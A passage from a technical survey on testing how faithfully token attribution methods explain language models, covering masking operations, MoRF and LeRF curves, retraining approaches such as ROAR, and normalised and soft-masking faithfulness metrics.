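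Ranking sentences requires another step that combines each sentence's token scores into one number, and the sum and the mean can give different rankings. A sentence of 20 tokens that score 0.1 each has a sum of 2.0 and a mean of 0.1. A sentence of four tokens that score 0.3 each has a sum of 1.2 and a mean of 0.3. The long sentence therefore ranks first by sum and the short one by mean. CAGE uses the mean, while Liang and colleagues add up the positive scores.

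If token contributions add up, their sum over a sentence predicts how far the output score will fall when the whole sentence is masked, and their mean predicts the fall per masked token. The sum therefore suits a curve that counts masked sentences, while the mean suits one that counts masked tokens. On a curve that counts sentences, a ranking can also score better just by putting long sentences first, because the early steps then mask more text.

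Another way to save compute is to keep the token ranking but mask many tokens per step. Liang and colleagues use 20 steps for prompts of any length, so each step masks about 5% of the eligible tokens. The order of tokens within a step doesn't affect the result, so ties matter only when the tied tokens fall in different steps.

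## Ways of masking a token and what they do to the model

After ranking the tokens, the experimenter has to mask them, but a language model has no built-in way to represent a missing token. Samek and colleagues faced a similar problem with images and had to choose between noise, blur and constant colours. With text, the experimenter can replace the token, delete it and close the gap, or leave it in place and alter the model's calculations. Each option also affects the model in ways unrelated to the lost information.

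### Masking operations

The table shows the prompt "Name the capital of France" with "capital" masked.

| Operation | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Name the of France |
| Mask token | Name the (mask token) of France |
| Padding or end-of-sequence token | Name the (padding token) of France |
| Random token | Name the gravel of France |
| Plausible token | Name the president of France |
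| Zeroed embedding | The original prompt, with every number in the vector for "capital" set to zero |
| Blocked attention | The original prompt, but no other token can attend to "capital" |

Deletion shortens the prompt, so "of" moves from fourth place to third and "France" from fifth to fourth. Transformers use token positions in their calculations, so deleting one word also changes how the model processes the words after it. Deleting the word from the text instead of from the list of tokens may also change how the tokenizer splits the remaining text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* avoids deletion for both reasons. The length of a text can also be a clue, so *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) used a mask token that keeps the length constant.

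Models such as BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in gaps marked with a mask token, so they treat the token as an unknown word. Most generative models learned only to predict the next token, and their training included no mask tokens. If the vocabulary doesn't contain one, the tokenizer splits the written word "mask" and any brackets around it into ordinary tokens, and the model treats them as part of the text. If the experimenter adds a mask token to the vocabulary, its embedding is an arbitrary vector until someone trains it.

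Padding tokens have a similar problem. They normally fill short texts up to a common length, and the software usually blocks attention to them, so the model never learns what they mean. Yuan and colleagues replace the words of a question with padding tokens. Some models have no padding token and use the end-of-sequence token instead. Because that token marks the end of a text, the model may treat "of France" as the start of an unrelated text and ignore everything before the masked word. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace characters, which at least occur in ordinary text.

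A random token is one the model saw in training, but it brings in false information. A plausible token keeps the sentence natural, but it can change the question. If "president" replaces "capital", the response "Paris" becomes unlikely because the answer should now be a person. The drop in its probability therefore measures the effect of the new word as well as the loss of the old one. The experimenter can average the output over many plausible words, weighted by their probability, but this multiplies the number of model runs.

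When a token's embedding is set to zero, its position still receives some attention, because softmax turns an attention score of zero into a positive weight. The position also attends to the tokens before it, so after the first layer it carries a mixture of their content.

Blocking attention comes closest to removing the token without moving the others. The experimenter has to zero the attention from every other position to the masked token in every layer. If the block covered only the later layers, "of" and "France" would already have absorbed some information from "capital" and could pass it on. Some software counts only the visible tokens when it numbers positions, so blocking then shifts the later tokens just as deletion does. Blocking attention and zeroing embeddings require access to the model's internals, so neither works with a service that accepts only text.

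### Step size and the number of runs

Masking one token at a time gives the most detailed curve but takes the most runs. Yuan and colleagues sort the tokens into at most 20 groups of roughly equal size, which takes 21 runs per curve. *Attention Consistency* masks fixed percentages of the context, up to 20%.

For a prompt of 200 tokens, the MoRF and LeRF runs together need the following numbers of evaluations.

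| Schedule | Steps per order | Evaluations for both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, to the end | 200 | 400 |
| 5% at a time, to the end | 20 | 40 |
| 10% at a time, to the end | 10 | 20 |
| One token at a time, up to 20% | 40 | 81 |
| 5% at a time, up to 20% | 4 | 9 |

A schedule that stops early needs one extra evaluation, because its two runs share only the full prompt. More comparisons also require more evaluations. Testing five attribution methods with two masking operations takes about 4,000 evaluations per prompt when masking one token at a time, and about 400 when masking in 5% steps.

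Coarse steps hide which token lowered the probability, because a 10% step masks 20 tokens of a 200-token input together. They also change the area, so areas are comparable only when they come from the same schedule. Suppose that masking the top token alone lowers the probability of the response from 0.90 to 0.10, where it stays. The average over the MoRF run is 0.104 with single-token steps but 0.173 with 10% steps, because the starting value is then one of 11 points instead of one of 201.

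Stopping at 20% keeps the masked prompts closer to ordinary text and focuses the test on the part of the ranking that tends to be most reliable. In tests on text classifiers, Madsen, Meade and colleagues found that the largest drops usually came when about 10% or 20% of the tokens were masked, and that the rankings became noisy further down. But because both orders stop at 20%, the order of the middle 60% of tokens doesn't affect the result.

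### The out-of-distribution objection

A prompt with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual test can't show whether a drop in performance comes from the lost information or from the unfamiliar input.

They showed how large the effect can be using ResNet-50, an image classifier that gets 76.68% of ImageNet images right. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed because it had never learned to handle such images.

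Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A linear model's accuracy still fell quickly, which made a useless ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held steady until they removed the first informative input.

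However, the dataset can also be interpreted differently, because all 16 inputs share a strong random disturbance and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel it out. Removing them interferes with a calculation that the model performs. An attribution that ranked them as irrelevant would therefore be wrong about the model, even though it would describe the data correctly.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the original form of the objection for a related reason. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop is not in doubt, because the prediction changed when the input did. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

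Hase and colleagues object that people expect attribution scores to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends partly on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights and the order of the training examples. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. Every masked input is then the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model's output for it is largely arbitrary, yet every attribution score depends on that output. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, and apply the same argument to tests of attribution scores.

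To find out which operations disturb a model least, they trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews). They then masked a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy least, and the better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 5.5 percentage points. On SST-2, zeroing the embeddings was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token for BERT, and deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa.

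Averaging over plausible words was often more than ten points worse than the best operation, even though it might be expected to produce the most natural inputs. Hase and colleagues use the loss of accuracy to measure how unfamiliar an input is, but a filled-in word can also lower accuracy by providing evidence for the wrong class. Their results for the mask token probably don't extend to generative models, because BERT and RoBERTa were both trained with it.

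### Retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues' answer was to retrain the model, in a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, where a larger drop means a better attribution method.

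They repeated the training five times for each combination of method and share of pixels. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking.

ROAR makes the masked images familiar, but it evaluates a new model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or the new model may have learned to use other pixels that contain the same information.

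Madsen, Meade and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." The original model may rely on "great", and a faithful attribution method would identify that word as important. But after someone masks "great" and retrains, the new model can rely on "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution method looks unfaithful.

Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, retrains the model, computes new scores from the retrained model, and then masks the next 10%. "Liked" would now rise to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round. On a set of long medical records, gradient scores beat random masking only in the recursive version. The researchers also tried masking one token per round, which changed the results but not their conclusions.

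The test still measures how well an attribution method suits a type of model, rather than how faithfully it explains a particular model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients did worse than random for a recurrent network but was the best of the three methods tested for RoBERTa. Madsen, Meade and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the computation needed for repeated training.

Retraining also creates a new source of error, because the pattern of masking can reveal the correct label. If the attribution method picks out "bad" as evidence for negative reviews, the experimenter masks it in those reviews only. "Bad" then remains only in positive reviews, so the retrained model can use it as a sign of praise. Rong and colleagues measured a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They trained a classifier only on maps of which pixels an attribution method had selected, without the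 colours. It got almost 80% right, compared with 85% for a classifier that used the full images.

ROAR can also reward changes to the attribution scores that add no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running the test, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing one solid block does more damage than removing scattered pixels, because the pixels around each scattered one hold much the same information. When half of each image was removed from a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 28% for a random block and 71% for random pixels, though neither choice used any knowledge of the model. Text may behave similarly, since a missing phrase is harder to guess than the same number of missing words scattered over a page.

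ROAR is impractical for large generative models because it would require new training runs for every attribution method and masking level. It also can't test the explanation of a single response, because it measures accuracy over a whole dataset.

### Training the model to accept masking

Another approach is to train a model once on randomly masked text and then use it in the test without further training. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, with 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This reduced accuracy on unmasked text by 0.7 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the masking operations almost disappeared.

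Training the models on masked text also reversed the order of two attribution methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors searches for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency, where lower is better. With the ordinary models, LIME scored 20.0 and Anchors 11.9. With the models trained on masked text, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extended the idea to any amount of masking. RoBERTa's original training masked only a small share of the tokens, while a masking test masks up to 100%, and ordinary fine-tuning can make the model lose its ability to handle the mask token altogether. The paper's fine-tuning method leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each example in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the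 tokens at random.

Across 16 classification datasets, this training caused no general loss of accuracy on ordinary text. With every token masked, the resulting models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary models did worse. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity on masked test inputs with its normal range. After the new training, they found almost no sign of out-of-distribution inputs, although this check can't prove there were none.

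They then ran a MoRF test, recomputing attribution scores after each step but not retraining the model. On SST-2, the area between the random curve and the attribution method's curve was 51.6 for occlusion and 31.8 for Integrated Gradients, on a percentage scale. A search that directly optimised the masking order reached 56.4. Occlusion has an advantage here because it computes its scores by masking tokens, as the test does.

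This approach avoids ROAR's main flaw only if people use the specially trained model itself. Fine-tuning a copy for the test would mean evaluating a different model, as ROAR does. Fine-tuning also requires training data and access to the model's weights. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes models for the same purpose on several types of data, leaves limited training data to future work.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar warn that their method does not carry over directly to generative models. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) had already tried something similar with GPT-2, which predicted poorly when words were missing from its context. Fine-tuning it on texts with randomly dropped words, alongside ordinary training, made its predictions from partial contexts more consistent. For models that follow instructions, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest saying in the prompt that some of the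 text may be redacted, which takes less compute than fine-tuning. The experimenter would have to check whether the model then treats the gaps as missing information.

### Replacing tokens with natural text

The experimenter can also leave the model unchanged and make the masked input look normal. Rong and colleagues did this for images by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Without retraining, the rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF orderings of attribution methods was 0.01 with a constant colour and 0.58 with this filling. The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. Skipping retraining reduced the time to evaluate one attribution method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

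Averaging neighbouring words makes no sense, so the equivalent for text is a second language model that fills the gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, built such a test for autoregressive models. It uses a predictor, the model under study, and an editor, which rewrites its input:

1. The predictor labels a text, for example as a positive review.
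2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the second most likely one.
3. The experimenter masks the top 10% and gives the editor the gapped text along with the second label.
4. The editor fills the gaps so that the text fits that label.
5. If the predictor's label doesn't change, the experimenter masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

An attribution method does well if the label changes after little masking. Because the editor is designed to change the prediction, the test resembles an adversarial attack.

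Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, as the predictor: one fine-tuned for each dataset and the standard instruction-tuned model. They trained three editors, based on two sizes of Pythia and on GPT-J. They measured each text's likelihood under the predictor and counted a masked text as out-of-distribution if it was less likely than 99% of the original ones. The table gives the share of such texts for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 50%. The columns show which attribution method chose the tokens.

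| Replacement | Gradient norm | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia-1.4B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Editor, Pythia-2.8B | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Editor, GPT-J | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Nearly every prompt with mask tokens was out-of-distribution, as one would expect for a generative model. Blocked attention also did poorly here, though it was one of the two best operations for BERT and RoBERTa.

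Deletion made 20% of the texts unnatural when the tokens were chosen by gradient norm, but 81% when they were chosen by KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values. This is a problem for any comparison of attribution methods, because two rankings can cause very different amounts of disturbance even when the operation and the number of masked tokens are the same. The LeRF run can't fully correct for this.

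For the fine-tuned models, the share was never above 2.3%, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point to earlier research in which fine-tuning made models worse at recognising unusual text, so the measure may be less sensitive for these models, and a low share doesn't necessarily mean that masking was harmless.

They then compared how the attribution methods ranked under seven replacements (the three editors and the four simple operations). For the fine-tuned model, all seven produced similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, the editors still produced similar rankings, but correlations involving the simple operations were low. The similarity among the editors' rankings is encouraging but not conclusive, since all three editors had the same kind of training and may share the same biases.

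The predictor also affected how useful the attributions were. With the smaller Pythia editor on SST-2, the fine-tuned model needed an average of 33.5% masking with tokens chosen by gradient norm and 44.6% with tokens chosen at random. The instruction-tuned model needed 40.8% with occlusion, its best method, and 44.8% with random choice. On a set of news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for the instruction-tuned model.

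If the label doesn't change in this test, the ranking may be wrong or the editor may have written a poor replacement. The editor may also exploit a shortcut in the predictor, such as a word that triggers one label regardless of context. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification. An open-ended response has no second label for the editor to target, so the experimenter would need to supply an alternative response or let the editor fill the gaps without a target.

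### Checking whether the ranking of methods survives

Amara and colleagues compared blocked attention with random replacement on GPT-2 and the larger, more capable Mistral 7B. They masked the lower-ranked words in sentences of 5 to 15 tokens and measured how much the next-word prediction changed. For Mistral 7B, the two kinds of masking gave nearly the same results. For GPT-2, all the attribution methods looked slightly less faithful with random replacement, probably because the random words changed the meaning of the words that remained. The choice of masking did not change the ranking of the attribution methods for either model.

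This seems to conflict with the low correlations for the instruction-tuned Gemma, but the studies measured agreement differently. Amara and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods separately for each text, using a score with only a few possible values, and then averaged the correlations. Rankings for single texts can be noisy even if the overall order is stable. Amara and colleagues also compared only two operations on short sentences, and neither produces natural text.

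More recent results suggest that measured faithfulness depends strongly on how tokens are masked. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with replacement tokens drawn from the same kind of text and found differences in measured faithfulness of up to 44 percentage points. Under deletion, the attribution scored worse than random in 18 of 56 English test set-ups. Replacement tokens may have the opposite bias and make a good ranking look weaker, because they can preserve some of the information that the experimenter meant to remove.

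No single operation is therefore a safe default for generative models. An experimenter should use at least two that work differently, such as blocked attention and natural replacement. At least one of them should be an operation that none of the attribution methods uses to compute its scores. If the model is available only through a text interface, the experimenter can use deletion instead of blocked attention.

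A comparison should use the same masking operation and the same steps for every attribution method. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* likewise recommends comparing results only under identical perturbations. The experimenter should report the ranking of the attribution methods under each operation, along with a random ranking and, where possible, the share of masked prompts to which the model assigns unusually low probability. If method A beats method B under both operations, the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of masking. If their order changes, the experimenter should report both results rather than average them to pick a single winner.

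## Comparing scores across methods, models and prompts

The areas for two attribution methods are directly comparable when both methods are tested on the same prompt with the same model, masking and steps. A single area is much harder to interpret. An ABPC of 0.10 may be poor on one prompt and impossible on another, because the possible range depends on the model, the prompt, the starting probability of the response and how much of the prompt the test masks.

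Take two invented prompts of four tokens each, where every token adds a fixed amount to the output score.

| | Factual question | Request for a story |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the full prompt | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Score with everything masked | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Contributions of the four tokens | 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 |
| Highest possible ABPC | 0.430 | 0.046 |

A method that scores 0.20 on the question has missed more than half of the attainable area, while a perfect ranking for the story scores less than a quarter as much. The story's score starts lower, so it can fall less. Its tokens also contribute more evenly, so their order matters less. If all four tokens contributed equally, every ranking would score zero.

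Scores also depend on the masking range. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages the drop in the answer's log-probability after masking one to five tokens in short contexts, but 1% to 5% of the tokens in long ones. Five tokens are half of a ten-token prompt, so the two averages reflect very different amounts of masking. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, which stops at 20%, divides its areas by 0.20. A constant gap of 0.30 over that range has an area of 0.06, which becomes 0.30 again after the division, but this corrects only for the width of the tested range.

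### The lowest and highest attainable scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows with four toy models that even perfect attributions can get very different scores. Each model has four inputs and outputs 1.0 when all are present. The AOPC columns come from the paper, and the last column is derived from the same models. As in the paper, all the values here leave the unmasked input out of the average.

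| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Highest ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the four inputs | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.25 |
| Adds 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| Adds 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present, and 0.3 if either of the last two is | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.20 |
| Adds 0.7 if both of the first two are present, and 0.3 if both of the last two are | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.20 |

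In a MoRF run, the worst ranking for the fourth model scores higher than the best ranking for the third. ABPC removes this difference, because an interaction between two inputs affects both masking orders equally. The second model can still reach more than twice the ABPC of the first, because it relies mostly on one input.

Edin and colleagues rescale each AOPC by its limits for the same model and input:

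$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The best MoRF ranking then scores 1 and the best LeRF ranking scores 0. The equation in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which must be a slip, since their algorithm subtracts the lower one. Subtracting the normalised LeRF score from the normalised MoRF score gives ABPC divided by the distance between the limits. The result can stay below 1 even for the best ranking, because there may be no single ranking that reaches both limits. For the third toy model, it is at most 0.20 / 0.275 = 0.73.

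The exact version tries every possible order of the $N$ tokens. Twelve tokens have about 479 million orders but only 4,096 different masked prompts, so storing the outputs would avoid most of the computation. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one token at a time. At each step, it extends the $B$ best partial orders by every remaining token and keeps the $B$ best results. One search looks for the highest AOPC and another for the lowest. Because beam search can miss the true highest and lowest values, a very good ranking may score slightly above 1.

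The two searches together take about $B \times N^2$ runs of the model. With a beam size of 5, they took about a minute on BERT for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. For a language model with a 1,000-token prompt, they would take about five million runs, compared with 2,000 for the masking test. Ranking 20 sentences instead of 1,000 tokens would reduce the searches to about 2,000 runs. The experimenter can reuse the limits for every attribution method if the masking stays the same.

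Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve text classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and around 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

They then compared the rankings on longer texts before and after normalisation, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

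| Dataset | Ranking of models, MoRF | Ranking of models, LeRF | Ranking of methods, MoRF | Ranking of methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of the models much more than the order of the attribution methods. A correlation of 0.25 means that only about five in eight pairs of models kept their order. This is a problem for the eleven studies Edin and colleagues found at leading conferences that compared raw scores between models. A common scale removes one source of error from such comparisons, but it doesn't make them reliable.

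Normalisation applies the same shift and scaling to every method on a given prompt, so it can't change their ranking on that prompt. It can change the ranking over a whole dataset, because prompts with a narrow range gain weight in the average. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for ranking methods on one model but recommend it for interpreting a single score.

The search needed a beam size of 1,000 on AG News before the limits stopped changing, even though the texts are short. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these texts affect the prediction only when masked together, so a search with a small beam misses the best order. Open-ended responses may well have the same problem, since a prompt often states an important fact more than once.

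### Scaling each curve by its endpoints

A much cheaper correction uses two values that a complete masking test already records, the output score $f_0$ for the full prompt and $f_L$ for the fully masked one:

$$r_k = \frac{f_k - f_L}{f_0 - f_L}$$

Every curve then starts at 1 and ends at 0. In the example at the start of this section, the highest ABPC becomes 0.43 / 0.85 = 0.51 for the factual question and 0.046 / 0.35 = 0.13 for the story. The scaling corrects for differences in starting score but not in how evenly the tokens contribute, so the best results still differ by a factor of almost four.

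Dividing by the difference between the full-prompt and fully masked scores gives unstable results when that difference is small. If the score falls only from 0.30 to 0.28, a random fluctuation of 0.01 is half the scale. If the fully masked prompt scores higher than the full one, the difference is negative and the normalized curve is inverted. Experimenters should therefore set a minimum difference in advance and report how many prompts fall below it.

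Yuan and colleagues, who tested models that take images and text, scale their curves this way and then force them to move in one direction. They replace each value with the lowest so far in the deletion run and the highest so far in the insertion run. For example, a scaled deletion curve of 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0 becomes 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, and its average falls from 0.52 to 0.32.

The adjustment hides the jump from 0.2 to 0.8, which may come from a token that opposed the response or from a model that reacts erratically to damaged prompts. It also gives random rankings an advantage. Without the adjustment, insertion minus deletion averages zero for a random ranking when both runs use the same masking. The adjustment lowers one curve and raises the other, which makes the average positive whenever the output fluctuates. Researchers who use it should also publish the unadjusted curves and apply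 the same process to random rankings.

### The area against a random ranking

"Area between curves" can also mean the area between an attribution method's MoRF curve and the curve for random masking. Madsen, Meade and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 with Recursive ROAR, which retrains the model after each round of masking. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later used the measure without retraining.

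If $b_k$ is the random curve and $p_k$ the method's curve, the relative area between curves (RACU) is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area of } (b_k - p_k)}{\text{area of } (b_k - b_L)}$$

The denominator represents an ideal ranking that immediately lowers performance to the fully masked level. In both papers, the curves show performance over a whole dataset, but the calculation also works for a single prompt. Here is the earlier "Paris" example with an invented random curve added.

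| Tokens masked | MoRF | Random | LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The area between the random and MoRF curves is 0.204 by the trapezoidal rule. Dividing this by the denominator, 0.369, gives a RACU of 55%. The area between the LeRF and random curves is 0.242, and the two areas add up to 0.446, the ABPC under the same rule. RACU leaves out the LeRF run, which contributes more than half of the ABPC here.

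The ideal in the denominator also cannot be reached when there are few steps, because it assumes that performance has collapsed before any token is masked. Even if masking "France" lowered the probability straight to 0.05, RACU would be only 77%. With hundreds of steps, this effect is negligible.

RACU can also exceed 100% when attribution scores keep their signs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar obtained 171% on the sentiment dataset SST-2 with signed occlusion scores, but 55% with absolute values. Masking only the tokens that support the correct label can push the classifier towards the opposite label, so its accuracy falls below that on fully masked text. They therefore also report the undivided area, though they still find RACU useful for comparing models.

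### Soft masking

All these areas depend only on the order of the attribution scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) uses the sizes of the scores by partially masking each token.

Their method, soft masking, randomly sets numbers in each token's embedding vector to zero. It requires scores between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, it keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's score. With a score of 0.8 and a vector of 1,000 numbers, it keeps about 800. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps each number with a probability of one minus the score, which leaves about 200.

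Let $d_{\text{keep}}$ and $d_{\text{remove}}$ be the drops in the predicted class's probability in these two tests, with any rise counted as zero, and let $d_0$ be the drop when every vector is zero. The normalised soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and normalised soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{keep}}}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

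Higher is better for both. The division by $d_0$ is endpoint normalisation again, with the same weakness when $d_0$ is small.

Zhao and Aletras checked how often each measure rated a real attribution method above random scores, using five methods and four classification datasets. Soft-NC did so in 52.9% of cases, against 39.4% for the version that masks whole tokens. Soft-NS did so in 46.2%, against 34.9%. The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but random guessing would be right half the time. The low figures may partly reflect ties, since counting every rise as zero can give the real and random scores the same result. Even so, they are weak evidence that the soft measures can identify a faithful attribution.

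Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted both measures to text generation. They found that the probability of one particular token often fell almost to zero after any soft masking, which left little to compare. They therefore measure the change in the whole next-token distribution, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p(v)} - \sqrt{p'(v)}\right)^2}$$

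Here $p(v)$ and $p'(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ before and after masking. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. It replaces the drop in probability in both formulas. For longer responses, Zhao and Shan calculate the measures at every fifth generated token and average the results.

They report the logarithm of each score divided by the score for random attributions, so 0 means no better than random. On a task where the prompt strongly suggests one word, their own attribution method averaged 5.4 on Soft-NC. If the logarithm is natural, that is more than 200 times the random score. Since a Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, masking by random attributions must have hardly changed the model's output. It is therefore doubtful that the real and random attributions removed similar amounts of the prompt.

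### Fixing the amount retained

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes this objection directly. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the prompt in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test. On IMDB film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the original measures gave these results:

| Source of the scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
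|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (the paper's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, apparently because they kept the most words. The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and prompt so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

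$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The experimenter then calculates Soft-NS and Soft-NC from the adjusted scores to get π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. The paper uses 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, averages over 15 random maskings at each, and takes the area under the resulting curve. This requires 285 masked inputs per measure. The paper's formula keeps or zeroes whole token vectors, whereas Zhao and Aletras treat each number in the vector separately.

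Raising scores to a power keeps their order but changes their proportions. Suppose method A scores four tokens 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and method B gives each exactly half as much. With a target mean of 0.4, A's scores stay the same, while B's become about 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. Both methods now keep the same expected amount, but B's attribution looks less selective, although their original scores differed only in scale. Scores of exactly zero stay at zero for any positive power, so a method that gives 60% of the tokens a zero can't reach a target of 0.5.

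The correction removed the clearest anomaly, as random scores fell from second place to last on π-Soft-NS for the same film reviews. They also had the lowest π-Soft-NS average over five datasets for each of the three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. π-Soft-NC separated real methods from random scores less clearly. With the 70B model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.420, attention 0.416 and random scores 0.377, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input × gradient did worse than random.

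Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC for all three models, but one of those results depends on a single dataset. With one of the two smaller models, it scored 2.398 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and between 0.315 and 0.797 on the other four datasets. Scores above 1 are possible because partial masking can change the output more than zeroing everything. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average for that model would be 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552).

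### Comparing methods on the same prompts

With so many measures available, an experimenter should choose the main one before seeing the results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each favor opposite explanations of the same output. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting how much the output will change from the attribution scores. Suppose the true contributions of two tokens are 0.50 and 0.40. Scores of 0.45 and 0.46 have low infidelity but put the tokens in the wrong order, while scores of 5 and 4 have high infidelity but put them in the right order.

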